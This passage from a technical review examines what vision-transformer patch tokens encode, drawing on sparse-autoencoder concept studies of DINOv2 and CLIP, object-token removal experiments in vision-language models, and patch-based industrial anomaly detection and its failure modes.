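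Suppose the dictionary contains "fur" $(1,0)$, "brown" $(0,1)$ and "rabbit" $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the token is $(3,4)$. Fur at strength 3 plus brown at strength 4 reconstructs the token exactly, with a penalty of $7\lambda$. Rabbit at strength 5 does too, with a penalty of only $5\lambda$, so the autoencoder activates "rabbit" alone, even though the network may have computed fur and brown separately. The list of active concepts therefore depends partly on the sparsity penalty.

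Many vision studies replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active concepts. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which set no such limit, found 300 to 700 active concepts per patch token in CLIP, compared with 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2. A limit of eight or thirty makes a token easier to read, but the token may hold more concepts than the limit allows.

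### Concepts in DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's base model with registers, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. Each image has 261 tokens (256 patches, four registers and [CLS]). The dictionary has 32,000 concepts, of which eight are active per token, and the reconstructions explain more than 88% of the variance. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different concepts in each training run, so Fel and colleagues required every concept to be a weighted average of real tokens to make the results more stable.

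They then examined which concepts linear layers use for different tasks. If $\mathbf{Z}$ holds the activations, $\mathbf{D}$ the dictionary and $\mathbf{W}$ the weights of the linear layer, the importance of each concept for each output is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathbf{Z})\,\mathbf{D}\mathbf{W}^\top$$

or its average activation times its effect on the output. The 50 most important concepts for segmentation all follow the outlines of objects. Depth estimation relies on concepts for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

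For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts for classification is active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. Hiding the animal switches them off, so they are not background detectors. Fel and colleagues therefore draw two maps for each concept, one of the tokens where it is active and one of the image areas whose removal switches it off. For an Elsewhere concept, the first map covers the background and the second covers the animal.

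They interpret these concepts as a learned negation, meaning roughly that the object exists but isn't here. The masking examples support this, but the importance ranking may exaggerate how much the classifier relies on such concepts, because a concept can rank high just by covering a large area. A concept with strength 1 on 200 of 256 patches has an average activation of 0.78, while an ear detector with strength 3 on ten patches averages only 0.12.

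Hundreds of concepts are active only on registers. They represent properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting, lens effects and artistic style. Only one concept is exclusive to [CLS], and it is active in every image, so it carries no information about any particular image. The autoencoder gains little by reserving concepts for one token in 261, so [CLS] may still hold substantial information of its own. Three other concepts are active across the whole dataset and encode whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom.

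Fel and colleagues doubt that a list of directions correctly describes these tokens. They propose that a token is a sum of mixtures, each blending a few typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals or brown among colors. Ten such examples per image reconstructed the tokens better than the autoencoder did. However, they fitted the examples to each image separately, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images, which gives their proposal an advantage in the comparison.

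### How grass can encode a rabbit

A simple calculation can produce an Elsewhere concept. Suppose attention has copied part of the image summary into every token. One number, $r$, then encodes whether the image contains a rabbit, and another, $h$, whether this patch shows one. A concept with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-h)$ behaves as follows:

| Patch | $r$ | $h$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass beside a rabbit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
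| The rabbit's ear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass in an empty meadow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every image that activates this concept contains a rabbit, so someone labeling it from its top images could easily call it "rabbit". The map labeled "rabbit" would then mark the grass but not the rabbit. The grass token does encode that a rabbit is present, so this is not an error in the autoencoder.

Probes have the same problem. A probe trained on tokens with image-level labels can learn $r$ and detect a rabbit in any patch of a rabbit picture. Labeling individual patches helps if the training set includes grass patches from rabbit pictures as negative examples, because the probe then has to use $h$.

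### The same tool on different models

Kravets and colleagues compared DINOv2, CLIP and I-JEPA, which learns only by predicting features of hidden patches. They connected each frozen image encoder to a language model through a linear layer. An extra loss trained this layer to produce tokens that an existing text autoencoder could reconstruct, so they could use the autoencoder's labeled concepts. For 380 COCO images, they took the most active concepts in each layer of the language model, kept those that matched a labeled object, and checked whether the token where each concept was most active lay inside the object's box.

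| Language model | DINOv2 (% inside box) | I-JEPA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.7 | 70.2 | 20.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.8 | 71.7 | 64.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 91.3 | 77.0 | 26.1 |

DINOv2 is clearly best with every language model. CLIP's score more than triples when only the language model changes, so the test measures the whole system, not just the encoder. The encoders also differ in size and training data.

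DINOv2's loss on masked patches is a more likely cause of its result than the "local-to-global" objective that Kravets and colleagues credit, because that objective uses only [CLS]. I-JEPA's lower score suggests that training on patch targets isn't enough by itself, which makes sense if the targets contain context from the rest of the image.

They also edited concepts at an object's tokens and checked whether the language model's description changed. With Gemma-2-2B and DINOv2, subtracting the object's concept removed the object from the description without adding invented details in 47 of 100 images, and failed to remove it in 4. With CLIP, the edit succeeded in 18 images and failed in 78, and with I-JEPA it succeeded in 8 and failed in 67. CLIP's concepts were much better located with Gemma-2-9B, but the edit still failed in 77 images. Editing also failed in 88 images with DINOv2 when the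 linear layer was trained without the extra loss, so good patch tokens are not enough for precise editing.

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested stability instead of location. They cut two crops from an image, shifted by one patch in each direction, and compared a concept's activations on the patches that both crops share. The earth mover's distance (EMD) between the two maps is the average distance that activation has to travel to turn one into the other. The contextual dependency score averages it over five images and divides by the diagonal $D$ of the shared grid:

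$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathbf{M}_{j,1}^{(m)},\mathbf{M}_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{M}_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $\mathbf{M}_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the maps of concept $j$ in the two crops of image $m$, scaled to sum to one. In a ViT-B/16, the shared grid is 13 by 13, and its diagonal is 18.4. If all the activation moves by three patches, the score is 0.16, just above the cutoff of 0.14 that separates stable from unstable concepts in CLIP's ViT-B/16.

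Most concepts were stable in CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and DeiT III. The unstable ones were mainly active on high-norm tokens, which often move to other patches when the crop shifts. [CLS] attention to ordinary patches also moved, by an average distance of 0.4 in DeiT III, 0.6 in DINOv2, 2.5 in CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 3.8 in SigLIP 2. The two image-text models were the least stable by this measure, but Ro and colleagues measured different layers in different models, from the ninth of twelve to the last.

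Removing each group of concepts from the tokens changed linear segmentation on ADE20K as follows:

| Base model | All concepts (mIoU) | Without unstable concepts | Without stable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| DINOv2 | 25.3 | 26.1 | 15.5 |
| DeiT III | 26.5 | 26.3 | 8.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 16.9 |

Ro and colleagues conclude that stable concepts carry local information and unstable ones global information. But the stable group contains 17,329 of the 24,576 concepts in CLIP's ViT-B/16, so removing it would probably do more damage whatever information it carries. Stable concepts also aren't necessarily local. An Elsewhere concept would count as stable because it covers the same background in both crops, even though it depends on an object in another part of the image.

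Training on captions seems to favor concepts that cover many appearances of one thing. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a CLIP concept for accidents that responds to both photographs and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, the same images activated several narrower concepts, such as crumpled metal. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that only DINOv2 had concepts for corners and depth, while only SigLIP had concepts that respond to both a shape and its written name. Broad concepts are useful for naming a thing but are little evidence of how well it can be located.

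*CFM* (2026) makes CLIP's concepts look more local by smoothing its patch tokens before training the autoencoder, using a small network that approximates the similarities between DINO's patches. The concepts then follow objects better, but each smoothed token mixes several patches, so the map no longer shows what CLIP stored in each patch.

### Anomaly detection as a monitor

Factories use patch tokens to find defects without having examples of them. The usual method, popularized by PatchCore, needs only pictures of good products. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a version for DINOv2:

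1. Run the frozen network on the normal images and store all their patch tokens in a memory bank $\mathcal{M}$.
2. Run it on a new image and find the nearest stored token for each patch token $\mathbf{p}_j$. The distance is the patch's anomaly score:

$$a_j = \min_{\mathbf{m}\in\mathcal{M}}\big(1-\cos(\mathbf{p}_j,\mathbf{m})\big)$$

3. Arrange the scores on the patch grid to get a map of likely defects.
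4. Average the highest 1% of the scores to decide whether the image as a whole is abnormal.

Suppose the bank holds $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,\,0.6)$. A new patch at $(0.6,\,0.8)$ has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.96, so its score is 0.04. A patch at $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ has similarities of −0.6 and 0, so its score is 1 and it stands out on the map.

*PatchEAD* (2025) compares encoders in patch-based anomaly detection on two sets of product photographs, MVTec and VisA. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen defective item (a whole image or a single pixel) scores higher than a normal one. In the batch setting, the method works from a batch of test images without normal reference images.

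| Setting | Encoder | MVTec, images (%) | MVTec, pixels (%) | VisA, images (%) | VisA, pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | MAE | 85.2 | 94.3 | 64.2 | 80.6 |
| Batch | DINOv2 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 87.5 | 96.9 |
| Batch | DINOv3 | 95.6 | 97.5 | 88.1 | 97.0 |
| One normal image | MAE | 77.6 | 90.7 | 56.7 | 76.5 |
| One normal image | CLIP | 91.6 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 94.5 |

MAE does worst, although its pixel targets are the most local of any objective here. A token can describe its own patch and still work poorly for this method, because the distance between tokens has to be large for a scratch and small for a harmless change in lighting. Zhu and colleagues found that MAE's tokens tend to match by hue, which may explain its poor performance.

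Pixel scores also make the maps seem more precise than they are. If a defect covers 1% of an image and a map marks it and another 5% of the image around it, all at the same strength, the pixel AUC is still 97.5%, although five-sixths of the marked area is normal. Per-region overlap (PRO) is stricter about small defects because it averages the share of each defect that the map covers, so a small scratch counts as much as a large dent. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* reports that, with one normal image per product, DINOv3 gets the best overall results and CLIP gets a PRO of only 70.9% on MVTec.

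CLIP can still be the better encoder for detecting that an image contains an anomaly. Using a bank of patch tokens, *TMUAD* (2025) reached an image AUC of 98.7% with CLIP and 97.2% with DINOv2 on MVTec, and 94.3% and 91.2%, respectively, on VisA. In its example maps, DINOv2 locates small defects more precisely, while CLIP responds to large ones. This pattern would make sense if CLIP's patches contain more information about the whole object, since a defect could then raise the scores of many patches at once. The study doesn't test that explanation and compares the encoders only by image-level scores.

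*SubspaceAD* (2026), which models normal patches as a low-dimensional subspace instead of storing them, found that the newer 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 did no better than DINOv2's smaller ViT-g and was weaker, especially at localization. The two models differ in patch width and in which layers worked best, as well as in training.

Some systems deliberately add context to patch features. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to detect defects in many kinds of products, scoring patches by how badly a decoder reconstructs the encoder's features. The same patch can be normal on one product and a defect on another, so the method subtracts [CLS] from the patch features to make them depend on the product. This makes sense for detection, but a patch's high score then no longer comes from the patch alone.

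A sparse autoencoder can help describe anomalies that an anomaly map only locates. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) combines PatchCore with an autoencoder of just 64 concepts. Intervening on those concepts raised a DINOv3 detector's AUC on five product categories by 2.9 points, from 89.7%.

### Removing an object's tokens

Vision-language models offer another way to locate information, because their encoder passes individual patch tokens to the language model. An experimenter can replace an object's tokens with an average token and see whether the language model still recognizes the object.

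Neo and colleagues did this with LLaVA 1.5, whose image encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14. They chose COCO photographs with one small object that the model named correctly. To exclude guesses from context, they kept only the photographs where the model could no longer name the object after they covered it with noise.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | No longer mentioned in a description (%) | Open question now wrong (%) |
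|---|---|---|
| The object's own (12.6) | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| With adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8 | 86.7 |
| With tokens up to two away (60) | 76.9 | 92.2 |
| High-norm tokens (3.1) | 5.1 | 3.3 |

They conclude that object information is highly localized. This holds at the scale of the whole image, since replacing a similar number of random tokens had much less effect. The evidence is weaker at the scale of single patches, because the model still mentioned two-thirds of the objects after their own tokens were replaced. Most of the information it needed seems to have been in the adjacent patches.

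In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the test on larger objects and included InternVL-3.5, a more recent model. Replacing an object's tokens lowered the share of objects correctly listed from 58.1% to 19.4% in the smaller LLaVA model and from 83.3% to 33.2% in InternVL. Replacing 8% of tokens at random, about as many as the object's tokens in LLaVA, lowered the share by at most 1.5 points. Replacing the high-norm tokens did no harm in either model, so these models don't need whatever object information those tokens contain.

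Between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers thus survived without the object's tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues had also excluded images where the model still found the object after software painted it out, which suggests that the surviving answers came from object content in other tokens. Some may still be guesses, because a baseline of 58% means that the question in the main test was harder than the one used for selection.

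Tokens also differ in what they contribute. Shuffling all of LLaVA's image tokens slightly improved its ability to list objects but left it hardly able to draw boxes around them. Shuffling only the tokens within the object left LLaVA's boxes unchanged but cut InternVL's box accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues' claim that the arrangement of tokens inside an object is largely irrelevant therefore holds for LLaVA but not for InternVL.

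Both encoders were trained contrastively, so these experiments can't compare objectives. Their results and the finding that CLIP's most active concept is often outside the object can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Removing the object's tokens tests whether they are needed, and they can be needed even if a background token has the highest activation for the object's concept.

### Where a patch monitor can fail

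In DINOv2, some concepts for motion blur are active only on registers, so a monitor that lists the concepts at each patch could miss them when a camera on a production line starts to shake. This is an inference from the dictionary, since Fel and colleagues didn't build a monitor. A nearest-neighbor detector might still detect the blur, because blur also changes local edges. Comparing [CLS] and the registers with stored ones from normal images would cover more cases, but an alarm from these tokens wouldn't show where in the image the problem is.

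Background patches that carry object content cause the opposite error, a detection in the wrong place. Kravets and colleagues measured this for concepts. It is only a plausible risk for anomaly maps, since a crack could change the image summary and, through attention, the tokens of distant patches. One check is to cover the suspicious patch and run the image again. If the token at that position still activates the concept, its content probably comes from elsewhere, though covering the patch may also disturb the network.

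The choice of layer can affect whether a defect is visible and where it appears. The last layer isn't always best for locating defects, and Guo and colleagues combine layers 3 to 10 of a 12-layer encoder. Outlier tests also depend on the layer. Ro and colleagues found tokens with norms above 100 in the next-to-last layer of DINOv2's base model, while Baxevanakis and colleagues found no distinct outliers in that model's output. Checking norms only in the last layer could therefore miss a patch whose token was an outlier one block earlier.

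A concept monitor can also fail because its dictionary lacks a concept for the problem. ImageNet, for example, contains many rabbits but few hairline cracks in glass, so an autoencoder trained on it may have no concept for such cracks. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that rare content may activate a broader, less precise concept. It may also fall in the part of the token that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct, which is up to 12% of the variance in Fel and colleagues' dictionary. Tracking the reconstruction error of each patch could therefore help detect a crack, but wouldn't identify it as one.
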